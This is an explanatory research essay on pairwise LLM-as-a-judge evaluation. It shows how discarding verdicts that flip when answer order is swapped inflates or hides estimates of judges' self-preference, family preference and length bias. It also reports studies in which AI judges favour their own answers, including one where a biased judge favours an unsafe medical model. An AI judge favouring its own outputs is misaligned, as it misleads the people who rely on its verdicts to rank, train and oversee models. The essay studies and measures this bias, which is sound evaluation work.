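# How filtering out inconsistent judgments distorts estimates of evaluator bias

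## Judging pairs in both orders, and why inconsistent verdicts are dropped

An LLM judge is a large language model, such as GPT or Claude, that researchers and companies use to assess what other language models write. The judge may score a response, answer a yes-or-no question about it, or compare two responses to the same question and say which is better. This last format, called pairwise comparison, is now very common. Gu, Jiang and colleagues report in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) that pairwise verdicts agree with human opinion more closely than scores do.

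Language models are used as judges because open-ended questions have no answer key and human raters are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Developers use such verdicts to rank models on benchmarks, supply the reward signal in training, help a model revise its own drafts and oversee other AI systems, according to *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025). A bias in the judge carries over into all of these uses. If the judge favours one company's models, for example, those models rank higher. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, point to a more serious case, in which a biased judge favours an unsafe model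 and so influences which model clinicians end up with.

Researchers therefore try to measure the biases of judges, but the order of the two responses can change the verdict. For this reason, many studies judge every pair in both orders, and some then discard the pairs whose verdict changed. Discarding these pairs may distort the estimates of the judge's other biases.

### One pair, two orders

Suppose a researcher suspects a judge of favouring its own writing. She takes a question, the judge's answer and another model's answer. The judge's answer is the target response, the one the suspected bias would favour. She prompts the judge to compare the answers twice, with the target placed first and then second. If the judge has to pick a winner each time, the two verdicts can combine in four ways.

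| Verdict with target first | Verdict with target second | Outcome | Kind of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First slot | Second slot | Target twice | Consistent |
| Second slot | First slot | Other response twice | Consistent |
| First slot | First slot | First slot twice | Inconsistent |
| Second slot | Second slot | Second slot twice | Inconsistent |

Zheng and colleagues give an example of a judge choosing the first slot twice. GPT-4 compared an answer by GPT-3.5 with one by Vicuna-13B, a small open model. It called the GPT-3.5 answer more detailed when that answer came first, but chose Vicuna's after the two were swapped.

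There are two simple ways to compute an estimate from these outcomes. A full-data estimate uses every pair and averages the two orders, so an inconsistent pair counts as half a win for each response (half credit). A filtered estimate uses only the consistent pairs. The retention rate is the share of pairs that the filter keeps.

Many prompts also let the judge call a tie. Two verdicts with three options each make nine combinations: the four above, a tie in both orders, and four mixed cases in which the judge names a winner in one order and a tie in the other. A mixed case may or may not count as inconsistent. Chen and colleagues count it as a win for the response the judge named, but a rule that requires a win in both orders would not. Gu and colleagues describe another format that splits ties into "both good" and "both bad", which makes sixteen combinations.

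Ties also change what a consistency rate means. A judge that chooses between two options by tossing a fair coin is consistent on half of all pairs. The study *mimeo* (2026), which examines AI skills compiled from experts' public work, points out that when ties are possible, the chance level depends on how often the judge uses wins, losses and ties. A judge that called ties at random 80% of the time and split the rest evenly between wins and losses would be consistent on 66% of pairs.

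### The biases at issue

**Position bias** is a tendency to pick a response because of where it appears in the prompt. It was severe in early judges. On pairs of very similar answers, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65.0% of the time, GPT-3.5 46.2% and Claude-v1 only 23.8%. Newer judges show much less of it. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the answers in 439 pairs and subtracted the changes that also occur when the judge gets the same prompt again. The swap changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond that baseline for five LLM judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024.

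The problem has not clearly been solved. In *CodeHOI* (2026), a study of AI agents that write code to animate hands and objects, four current judges changed their preference on 11.7% to 20.0% of 120 pairs when the order was reversed, though these figures include chance flips. Lukassen and colleagues also found position bias in all eight typed decision models they tested. These inexpensive models, which are increasingly popular as judges, return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text.

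**Self-preference** is extra support that a judge gives a response because the judge wrote it. **Family preference** is extra support for a response because another model in the judge's family wrote it, as when a large Qwen model favors a small Qwen model's answer. The two are easy to confuse in data. When Ansari and colleagues widened their comparison from single models to families, the effect hardly changed, but their family average still included each judge's own answers, so it could not separate the two.

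**Length bias** is a tendency to favour the longer response whether or not the extra words add anything. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026 judges penalise it. In the medical answers that Ansari and colleagues studied, however, doubling the length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher out of eight. These findings need not conflict, because a naturally longer medical answer may contain more medical information, while padding adds nothing new.

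### Three quantities that go by the name of bias

Papers report at least three different numbers as a judge's "bias", and they can point in opposite directions for the same judge.

The simplest measure of bias is the target's win rate, compared with one half. Chen and colleagues compute a version called the self-preference ratio, which is the share of all comparisons in which the judge chooses its own response. But a high win rate doesn't necessarily show bias, because good responses should win. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) note in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge may correctly prefer its own output 100% of the time against a much weaker opponent.

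A better comparison holds the response fixed and changes the judge. Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers with authorship hidden. Their main measure is the average rank an answer gets from the seven outside judges minus the rank it gets from its own author. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competitors' answers, but the panel as a whole also ranked Opus first by a wide margin, so that win rate alone doesn't show bias. On the fixed-answer measure, Opus ranked its answers 0.97 places higher than the outside judges did. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers above only 30.2% of competitors' answers, which would suggest no bias if win rate were the only measure, but it still ranked them 0.73 places higher than the outside judges did.

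The algebra behind this is short. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, write the average support that judge family *j* gives to responses from family *c* as

P(j,c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc

where μ is the overall average, a_j belongs to the judge, b_c is the general strength of the responses, and γ_jc is whatever this judge adds for this family in particular. The last term is the bias. If one asks how much more a judge supports its own family than it supports other families, the answer contains both b and γ, so strong families look biased. If one asks how much more a family gets from its own judge than from the other judges, b cancels. The choice mattered in their panel of four open-weight families. By the first comparison Qwen had a family preference of 0.160 and Yi had −0.004; by the second, both had 0.076.

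This measure also has a weakness, because it compares each judge with the other judges. If the whole panel shares a preference, perhaps for long answers, that preference cancels out along with answer quality.

Where a correct answer exists, researchers can count errors instead. Chen and colleagues used mathematics, factual and coding questions on which exactly one of the two responses was right. They measured how often a judge picked its own response when that response was wrong, and called this rate the harmful self-preference propensity. For Qwen2.5-72B on a set of mathematics problems, the rate was 86%, though the model chose its own response in only 55% of comparisons overall.

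A judge that wrongly votes for its own answer may not be favouring itself. If it could not solve the problem, it may also be unable to tell which solution is right. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading-comprehension set, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average 33.5% chance of winning, 7.6 percentage points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, they attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to this kind of uncertainty.

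### The case for dropping inconsistent pairs

There are good reasons to drop inconsistent verdicts. If a judge changes its preference when the responses are swapped, it is hard to say that it has one at all, and an analyst may reasonably treat the verdict as noise. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found good evidence for this reading. They compared judges' verdicts with human ratings of school texts and student essays, and found that reversals were concentrated in pairs that people rated as close. In one of their tests, GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. They interpret a reversal on a close pair as indecision. Some reversals also have nothing to do with order. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts on user questions when they received an identical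 prompt a second time.

The filter also removes verdicts based only on position. A judge that always picks the first answer would seem to prefer itself every time if its own answer always came first. When it judges each pair in both orders, all its verdicts are inconsistent, and the filter discards them. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) filtered for this reason in *Breaking the Mirror*. They wanted clean examples of self-preference from which to build a correction inside the model, so they ran each prompt in both orders and discarded the items that showed position bias. After filtering, they still named order effects as a major confounder.

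Half credit would neutralise slot-following too, since a judge that always picks the first slot then scores exactly one half. But it has a drawback, which Awuni and colleagues explain. A reversed pair counts as no preference in either direction, so if the judge leaned towards the target but the slot overrode that lean, the estimate misses it. When a judge reverses often, this pulls the full-data estimate towards one half. The filtered estimate arguably comes closer to showing which way a judge leans when it has a stable view. Li, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *CalibraEval*, call excluding reversed pairs, or treating them as ties, a straightforward method that improves consistency but may lose information.

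The noise argument is only partly right, however. If reversals were plain noise, they would split about evenly between the slots, and they often do not. Brocai and Becker found that 97% of GPT-5.4-mini's inconsistent pairs went to the first slot on one set of texts and 3% on the other. Reversals are also too frequent to be noise alone. If a judge picks the response it prefers with probability *p*, independently in each order, the chance of a reversal is 2p(1−p), which cannot exceed one half. Awuni and colleagues saw reversals above that limit, on 55.4% of pairs across their panel and on 78.8% for Gemma 2. On many of these pairs, the judge seems to have a weak preference that the slot overrides. That preference still exists, and a small bias may have most of its effect on such pairs.

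### Whether the remaining pairs are a fair sample

So the filter removes one bias. The open question is whether the pairs it leaves are a fair sample for measuring the others.

Dropping inconsistent verdicts may distort estimates of self-preference, because self-preference can affect which pairs are dropped. A pair is kept only when the judge prefers one response strongly enough to choose it in both orders, and any self-preference is part of that preference. If two answers are equally good, a judge with some self-preference may pick its own in both orders, so the pair is kept as a win for the target. If the other answer is slightly better, the same self-preference can offset that advantage and leave the judge nearly indifferent. The order of the responses then decides the verdicts, and the pair is dropped because they conflict.

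Dropping inconsistent verdicts can change the measured win rate. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders. It picks the target response both times in 40 pairs, picks the other response both times in 20, and changes its pick when the order is swapped in the remaining 40. The target's win rate is 60% across all 200 verdicts, but 67% if we drop the inconsistent pairs.

Filtering also undermines comparisons between judges, which are meant to hold the responses fixed, because each judge discards different pairs. In the panel of Awuni and colleagues, Qwen reversed itself on 42.1% of pairs and Gemma on 78.8%, so the consistent pairs came disproportionately from Qwen. Restricting the analysis to consistent pairs made the family preference about three times as large, but they call this a "post-outcome selection" and decline to treat the result as a corrected estimate.

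Statisticians call this kind of error selection bias, but the literature on language models uses the same phrase for something else. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind MT-Bench, used it for a model's tendency to choose particular option labels, such as "Option A". They traced this tendency mainly to the label and less to the position. Li and colleagues applied the term to LLM judges, for a preference for either a slot or a label, and *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it in a similar way for exam questions.

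In statistics, "selection bias" concerns the sample, not the options. *Use of genetic correlations to examine selection bias* defines it as the distortion between an estimate in the analysed sample and the true value in the population of interest. It can arise even after all the data have been collected. *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* gives the example of a researcher who estimates the effect of obesity on mortality only among people with heart disease, which obesity may help cause. Keeping only an LLM judge's consistent verdicts may create a similar problem, since the judge's bias may affect which verdicts are consistent across the two orders.

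## What published evaluations do with inconsistent pairs

Published evaluations follow no standard rule for inconsistent pairs. Some studies drop them, many count them as ties, and a few choose a winner at random or use the judge's probabilities to decide. The choice can change the result considerably, even though the judge's verdicts stay the same.

### The same 100 pairs under different rules

In the earlier example of 100 pairs, the target wins 40, the other response wins 20 and 40 are inconsistent. Suppose the judge picks the first slot twice in 30 of the inconsistent pairs and the second slot twice in 10. The target's win rate then depends on the rule for handling inconsistent pairs.

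| Rule | Calculation | Target's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop inconsistent pairs | 40 of 60 | 66.7% |
| Give each response half a win | 40 + 20 of 100 | 60% |
| Count only consistent wins, over all pairs | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Pick a winner at random | 40 + about 20 of 100 | about 60% |
| Use one order only, target first | 40 + 30 of 100 | 70% |
| Use one order only, target second | 40 + 10 of 100 | 50% |

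The target won 40% of pairs and the other response won 20%. This rule credits the remaining 40% to neither response, so a score below one half does not by itself indicate a bias against the target.

The last two rows differ because this judge favors the first slot. Zheng and colleagues mention an alternative that requires fewer judgments, which is to judge each pair once and assign the slots at random. This gives 60% on average, but with only 100 pairs the result would typically be off by about three points.

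### Studies that drop inconsistent pairs

Research on self-preference sometimes uses the filter. Barzdukas and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own summaries of 1,000 articles with summaries by GPT-3.5. Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the same summaries, and their majority verdict served as the reference for which was better. The researchers counted it as illegitimate self-preference when Llama chose its own summary but the majority preferred the other. They applied the filter to all four judges.

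Applying the filter to the reference judges as well can remove many more pairs. The methods section doesn't say whether a reversal by one reference judge removed the whole item or only that judge's vote. If it removed the item, and each judge was consistent on 80% of pairs independently of the others, only 41% of the items would remain. Judges probably tend to reverse on the same close pairs, so the real loss may be smaller, but the remaining items would then be disproportionately pairs with a clear difference in quality. The study's correction, a vector added to the model's internal activations, flipped up to 97% of the illegitimate verdicts, but because of the filter, this result covers only verdicts that had stayed the same after the swap.

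Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, use the same rule and report how often it applies. Five judges compared answers to multiple-choice questions about long texts, and Mahbub and Feng removed any decision that changed after the swap, calling it ambiguous. They acknowledge that this left each judge with a somewhat different set of pairs. The smaller models made more ambiguous decisions and so lost more of their pairs, which complicates one of the paper's main findings, that only the three larger models show harmful self-preference.

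The filter could also affect their test of a remedy. They replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms to make the answer harder for the judge to recognise. In four additional judges, accuracy on pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. If the synonyms also changed which decisions were ambiguous, part of that rise could come from a change in which pairs were kept rather than a change in the judge.

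Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, drop inconsistent pairs for a different purpose, which is to rank four models by the research proposals they write. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 1,200 pairs of proposals in both orders. It named the same winner twice on 950 of them, and only these enter the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning wins and losses into strength scores. Wang and colleagues call the other 250 "order-sensitive", including any pair with a tie in either order. They argue that a reversal marks a comparison the judge cannot resolve, and that averaging the two orders would hide this.

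They also publish the counts for each pair of models, so a reader can undo the filter. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two strongest models, had 72 order-sensitive pairs out of 200. Dropping these gives GPT-5.2 a win rate of 70% against Claude, while counting each as half a win gives 63%. Against DeepSeek-V3.2, the weakest model, only 16 pairs were order-sensitive, and the rates are 98% and 94%.

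The ranking stayed the same when Wang and colleagues scored all 250 pairs as ties. When they assigned the pairs in the most unfavourable way, the top two models stayed above the bottom two, though the order within each half could change. A filter may therefore have little effect on a ranking and still exaggerate the gap between two models.

### Studies that call a reversal a tie

Recording an inconsistent pair as a tie keeps it in the results only if the analysis later includes ties. In the 2023 MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues declare a win only if the judge prefers the same response in both orders, and otherwise record a tie. They report agreement with human experts both with and without ties and inconsistent verdicts. On answers to the first question of each conversation, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 66% of 1,343 votes when these were included and 85% of 859 votes when they were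 excluded. The study's headline figure of more than 80% comes from the smaller set, which leaves out 36% of the votes.

Part of the increase arises because the agreement expected by chance rises from 33% with three possible verdicts to 50% with two. Agreement among the experts also rose, from 63% to 81%, so removing ordinary ties probably explains much of the difference. The published vote counts combine ties with reversals, so readers cannot tell how many of the 484 missing votes were reversals.

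Leaving these votes out also makes judges look more alike. Zheng and colleagues compared three judges with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models.

| Judge | Agreement, all votes | Agreement, no ties or reversals | Votes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 48% |

The gap between the best and worst judge shrinks from 11 points to 4 when each judge's score covers only the votes where both the judge and the user named a winner. Zheng and colleagues noticed this and reported that GPT-4 was more decisive and had less position bias.

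Zheng and colleagues also left ties out of their early evidence on self-preference. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher win rate, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Their rule counts a reversal as a tie, so these estimates appear to exclude reversals. Zheng and colleagues did not conclude that the judges prefer their own answers, because the data were limited and the differences small.

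*JudgeProfile* (2026) reports a finding that reverses depending on whether unresolved verdicts are included. The study measures how far 19 judges agree on which response is better overall and on how the responses compare on specific attributes. When it left out unresolved verdicts, the judges agreed more about attributes than about overall preference. When it kept abstentions as a third category, they agreed more about overall preference, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.491, compared with 0.425 for attributes.

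The MT-Bench rule remains in use. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), for example, records a win only if both orders agree and counts every inconsistent pair as a tie. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, does the same and compares the results with human labels. A tie is correct only if the human label is also a tie, so an inconsistent pair counts as an error whenever people chose a winner. Even so, swapping the order raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human labels by 4.7 points. Apart from chance variation, the swap can only change a win to a tie, so the gain must come from pairs that people called ties.

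Chen and colleagues also call a reversal a tie, but they keep it in the total, so it lowers their self-preference ratio as much as a loss does. This corresponds to the 40% in the example. Their harmful self-preference propensity also keeps ties in the total, so discarding reversals did not inflate the 86% for Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics. But another of their measures, the share of a judge's votes for itself that are correct, excludes reversals because it uses only pairs that the judge awarded to itself.

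Their rule also gives more weight to mild preferences, because it counts a win in one order and a tie in the other as a full win. Zheng and colleagues would call the same pair a tie, and Wang and colleagues would drop it.

### Consistent wins over all pairs

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 20 judges to compare their own answers with other models' answers of about equal quality. They measured how often each judge picked its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it picked a designated target in both orders when other models wrote both answers. Using this baseline avoids the mistake of comparing the 40% with one half. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in both orders on 74.1% of pairs and the designated target in both orders on 43.4%, so its bias score is 0.307.

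If the choice of target in the baseline is arbitrary, the baseline should be about half the judge's consistency rate. Write *r* for the retention rate and *w* for the target's win rate among consistent pairs. If *r* is the same for both kinds of comparison, the score is

rw − r/2 = r(w − 1/2)

In the example, *r* is 0.6 and *w* is 0.667, which gives 0.10. Half credit gives the same answer, since 60% is 10 points above 50%. The filtered estimate is 16.7 points above 50% because it omits the factor *r*.

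The score is harder to interpret, however, when the two retention rates differ. Kimi-K2-Thinking picked its own answer in both orders on 0.7% of pairs and the designated target in both orders on 10.8%. Yang and colleagues interpret the difference as a preference for other models' answers. But the baseline suggests that Kimi was consistent on only about 22% of the pairs that other models wrote. The rule does not distinguish consistent losses from reversals, so Kimi may have chosen the other answer in both orders or reversed even more often when one of the answers was its own.

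A score near zero can also mean either that a judge is fair or that it cannot tell which answer is better. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.001, but it picked its own answer twice on only about 7 of 1,004 pairs. To distinguish the two cases, Yang and colleagues separately test whether each judge can pick the better answer when the difference in quality is large.

When the correct answer is known, much of this problem can be solved by reporting the share of all pairs that get the same decision in both orders and the share that get the correct decision in both. *PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) reports both shares, along with accuracy averaged over the two orders, for judges tested on 5,175 pairs of speech recordings. If the target were the right answer in all 100 example pairs, the consistent share would be 60%, the consistent and correct share 40%, and the average accuracy 60%.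 Dividing the correct share by the consistent share gives the filtered accuracy of 66.7%, so a reader can see both the filtered result and how many pairs it covers. In the study, all three measures ranked the five judges in the same order.

### Studies that give every pair a result

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, an earlier paper with the same title as Soumik's, object directly to the filter. They call its result the "consistent win rate", and argue that it overlooks pairs of similar quality, where position is more likely to decide the verdict. Their alternative is

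overall win rate = (C_w + (C_t + C_I)/p) / n

where C_w is the number of consistent wins, C_t the number of consistent ties, C_I the number of inconsistent results, *p* the number of responses the judge compares at once and *n* the number of comparisons. With two responses this is half credit, and with three an inconsistent result gives each response a third of a win. Shi and colleagues use the rate to measure how far apart two models are in quality. For that purpose the objection is strong, because a filter that removes close pairs will make the models look further apart than they are.

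*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), which uses a judge to choose among candidate solutions, picks the winner at random when the judge's verdicts in the two orders disagree. This gives each candidate half credit on average but adds noise.

A judge's probabilities can be more informative than its verdicts. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, record the probability the judge gives each response, average it over the two orders and pick the response with the higher average as the winner. Suppose a judge gives the target a probability of 0.9 when it appears first and 0.3 when it appears second. The verdicts conflict, but the average is 0.6, so the target wins. Roytburg and colleagues also average over both orders, using log-probabilities.

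This method can recover a preference that half credit would miss. Its result for the 100 example pairs could lie between 40% and 80%, depending on the probabilities behind the 40 reversals. It requires access to those probabilities, which some models do not provide. Chen, Wang and colleagues could not get them for their reference judges, so they gave the chosen answer a probability of 1 and the other 0. A reference judge's narrow preference therefore counts as much as a strong one, while the strength of the tested judge's preference still affects the result.

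### What the methods sections leave out

Methods sections usually give the rule for handling inconsistent pairs, but often omit how many pairs it affected and which ones. Barzdukas and colleagues give no count of discarded items in their main text. Mahbub and Feng report the frequency of inconsistent pairs for each judge, as does *CodeHOI*. Wang and colleagues break it down by the models they compare.

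Without such figures, a filtered estimate is hard to interpret. A win rate of 66.7% could come from 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 reversals, or from 64 wins, 32 losses and 4 reversals. Counting each reversal as half a win gives 60% in the first case and 66% in the second. If judges must always pick a winner, readers can calculate the result under every rule in the 100-pair table from four counts: the number of pairs in which the judge picked the target twice, the other response twice, the first slot twice and the second slot twice.

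Counts of excluded pairs don't show whether those pairs were closer in quality, or more open to self-preference, than the pairs that remained. Checking this requires results for individual pairs, which Mahbub and Feng have released, as has Soumik.

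## What a simple mathematical model of a judge predicts

A simple model of a judge can show how dropping inconsistent pairs changes an estimate, and when it does no harm. In the model, the judge's choice depends only on how much it prefers the target response and how strongly it favors whichever response is in the first slot. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative.

### Preference plus slot pull

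The model uses log-odds. If a judge picks the target with probability *p*, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of −1 correspond to a probability of 27%, 0 to 50%, 1 to 73%, 2 to 88% and 3 to 95%. On this scale, influences on a choice can be added together without pushing the probability above 100%.

Write θ for the order-free preference, meaning the log-odds with which the judge would choose the target if order had no influence. Write δ for the pull of the first slot. Then:

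log-odds of choosing the target when it comes first = θ + δ

log-odds of choosing the target when it comes second = θ − δ

A negative δ means that the judge favors the second slot. The model also assumes that the two verdicts on a pair, one for each order, are independent given θ and δ.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same model to 21 LLM judges and traces it to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977, which added order effects to the Bradley–Terry model. For a single pair, the model restricts almost nothing, because any two probabilities fit it. θ is the average of the two log-odds, and δ is half their difference. The substantive assumptions are independence, the interpretation of θ as what the judge would choose without order effects, and any claim that different pairs share the same θ or δ.

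A δ of 1 means that a judge choosing between two equally good responses picks the first 73% of the time. This pull is substantial but realistic. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) estimated the pull for 18 judges on one dataset. Llama 3.3 70B came very close to 1, and twelve judges had a weaker pull. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng et al., 2026) found values from −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat to 1.74 for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, and seven of its 15 judges had a pull stronger than 1 in one direction or the other. Even a strong pull matters little when the difference in quality is large. Claude Opus 4.8 had a pull of 1.36 and still identified the five best answers perfectly in the one set of items it judged.

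There is some evidence that slot pull adds to preference in this way. When Liu and colleagues included a position term in a model of 65,208 verdicts, its prediction error on unseen verdicts (measured as log loss) fell by 14% to 23% across four datasets. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) tested three judges that gave verdicts on a scale from −2 to +2. After they cancelled out preference by swapping the responses, Nemotron leaned towards the first slot by 0.89. When they put the same response in both slots, so that only position could matter, it leaned by 0.92. DeepSeek and Qwen fit this pattern less well. Both leaned towards the second slot by 0.33 in the swap test, but called a tie on more than 95% of the identical pairs. Either their pull varies from pair to pair, or the option of calling a tie hides it.

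### The odds among consistent pairs

Let p₁ be the probability that the judge picks the target when it comes first, and p₂ the probability when it comes second. Since the verdicts are independent, the probabilities multiply:

P(target twice) = p₁p₂

P(other response twice) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Dividing the first by the second gives the odds for the target among consistent pairs:

e^(θ+δ) × e^(θ−δ) = e^(2θ)

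The slot pull δ cancels out, so the filter completely removes position bias for pairs like this one. But it also squares the odds that the judge would give the target if order had no effect, from e^θ to e^(2θ). A judge that prefers the target by 3 to 1 appears to prefer it by 9 to 1, because a pair counts only if the same response wins in both orders.

When θ = 0.4 and δ = 1, the judge picks the target 80.2% of the time when it comes first and 35.4% when it comes second. It picks the target twice on 28.4% of pairs and the other response twice on 12.8%, so the filter keeps 41.2% of pairs. On most of the rest, 51.8% of all pairs, the judge picks whichever response comes first both times. The full-data win rate is the average of 80.2% and 35.4%, or 0.578. The filtered win rate is 28.4 out of 41.2, or 0.690. If order had no influence, the target's win rate would be 0.599.

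The next table keeps θ at 0.4 and varies the slot pull.

| Slot pull δ | Pairs kept | Full-data win rate | Filtered win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 0.599 | 0.690 |
| 1 | 41% | 0.578 | 0.690 |
| 2 | 22% | 0.542 | 0.690 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.518 | 0.690 |

The judge in the first row has no position bias, so all its reversals are noise. The filter still discards almost half its pairs and raises the win rate from the correct 0.599 to 0.690.

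The full-data estimate has the opposite problem. Cai and colleagues prove that averaging the two probabilities pulls a preference towards one half whenever δ is not zero, but never past it. Let D be the judge's chance of picking the first slot minus its chance of picking the second when the responses are equally good. Liu and colleagues calculate that, for close pairs, averaging multiplies the log-odds by about 1 − D². This factor is 0.79 when δ = 1, and 0.36 for a judge that picks the first slot 90% of the time on equal pairs.

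This shrinkage can be large in practice. On one dataset, averaging the two orders reduced Llama 4 Scout's measured sensitivity to quality to 54% of the position-adjusted value, and Gemma 3n E4B's to 71%. Shrinkage may also have affected the family preferences that Awuni and colleagues measured with half credit. They calculate that a judge choosing only by position would need to pick the first answer about 88% of the time to reverse its verdict as often as Gemma 2 did. That corresponds to a δ of about 2, which would shrink a small preference to about 42% of its size in log-odds.

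Allowing ties does not change the main result. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) adds a tie option to the model and shows that it drops out of the odds between the two responses. Among pairs where the same response wins in both orders, the odds are therefore still e^(2θ). The paper also shows that judging a pair in only one order reveals just the sum of preference and slot pull.

### Dividing by the retention rate

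In the earlier example of 100 pairs, the distances of the filtered and full-data estimates from one half differed by a factor equal to the retention rate. This rule holds in general, however the judge reaches its verdicts. Let T be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the target twice and O the share in which it picks the other response twice. The retention rate is r = T + O. Half credit gives a win rate of T + (1 − r)/2, so its excess over one half is

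T + (1 − r)/2 − 1/2 = (T − O)/2

The filtered win rate is T/r, and its excess over one half is

T/r − 1/2 = (T − O)/(2r)

The filtered excess is therefore the full-data excess divided by the retention rate. In the worked example, 0.078 divided by 0.412 gives 0.190, the distance from 0.5 to 0.690. The rule still holds with ties as long as any pair in which neither response wins both times counts as half a win for each response.

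If the filter keeps 41% of a judge's pairs, it makes the judge's apparent preference 2.4 times as large. If it keeps 95%, the increase is only about 5%. The filter can't turn a preference for the target into a preference against it, but it can badly distort a comparison between two judges if it keeps different shares of their pairs.

| Full-data win rates | Retention rates | Filtered win rates |
|---|---|---|
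| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 0.62 and 0.56 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.65 and 0.65 |

In the first row, both judges support the target equally, but after filtering, the second judge appears twice as biased because it reverses more often. In the second row, the first judge supports the target more, and filtering hides the difference. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, where filtering raised the measured family preference, some judges' retention rates differed by about this much or more.

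The full-data comparison can also be unfair. Half credit pulls win rates closer to one half for judges with fewer clear winners, so Gondara and colleagues avoid comparing levels across judges. The model supports their caution. Two judges with θ = 0.4 on every pair have identical preferences, but if one has δ = 1 and the other δ = 2, their full-data win rates are 0.578 and 0.542. In this case, the filter correctly gives both the same result.

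### Self-preference on close and lopsided pairs

The size of the distortion also depends on the items. To see this, split the order-free preference into two parts:

θ = q + s

Here q is the quality gap, positive when the target is better, and s is the judge's self-preference. Suppose the target is the judge's own answer and s = 0.5, which is fairly strong. Awuni and colleagues estimated a same-family effect of 0.27 to 0.30 in log-odds, although they used verdicts averaged over the order of the answers, which shrinks the effect.

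Suppose the judge's own answer is worse, so that q is negative and every verdict in its favor is wrong. The harm from self-preference is the increase in wrong verdicts when s rises from 0 to 0.5. The table shows this increase for δ = 1, calculated before rounding.

| Quality gap q | Wrong verdicts, all pairs | Rise | Wrong verdicts, consistent pairs | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.310 to 0.402 | 0.093 | 0.119 to 0.269 | 0.150 |
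| −2 | 0.158 to 0.227 | 0.069 | 0.018 to 0.047 | 0.029 |
| −3 | 0.069 to 0.106 | 0.037 | 0.002 to 0.007 | 0.004 |

Filtering raises the estimated harm by about 60% when the judge's answer is only moderately worse, but removes nearly 90% of the estimated harm when the answer is much worse. The filtered and unfiltered estimates agree at a quality gap of about −1.4.

The filter hides the harm on lopsided pairs because it counts a wrong verdict only if the judge makes the same mistake in both orders. At q = −3, self-preference raises the judge's chance of choosing its own answer from 11.9% to 18.2% when that answer comes first, but only from 1.8% to 2.9% when it comes second. Nearly all the extra mistakes happen in only one order, so the filter discards those pairs as inconsistent.

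Filtering could therefore exaggerate a judge's self-preference on a benchmark of close pairs and make the same judge look almost unbiased on a benchmark of obvious errors. In log-odds, however, filtering doubles the self-preference in every row, from 0.5 to 1. Self-preference appears to vanish at q = −3 because the result is a difference between two very small percentages.

Self-preference also changes how many pairs the filter keeps. It lowers the retention rate from 50% to 42% at q = −1 and raises it from 39% to 42% when the answers are equally good. Because quality and self-preference both affect whether a pair is consistent, consistency is a collider, a variable with more than one cause.

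The table treats q as known, but it cannot be estimated from verdicts alone. If the quality gap were 0.5 larger and self-preference 0.5 smaller, θ and every probability would stay the same. Xu and colleagues demonstrate this problem for a preference for elaborate answers. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the data contained no information about how to divide the judge's preference between quality and bias, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help. Their algebra applies to any fixed trait of a response, including its author.

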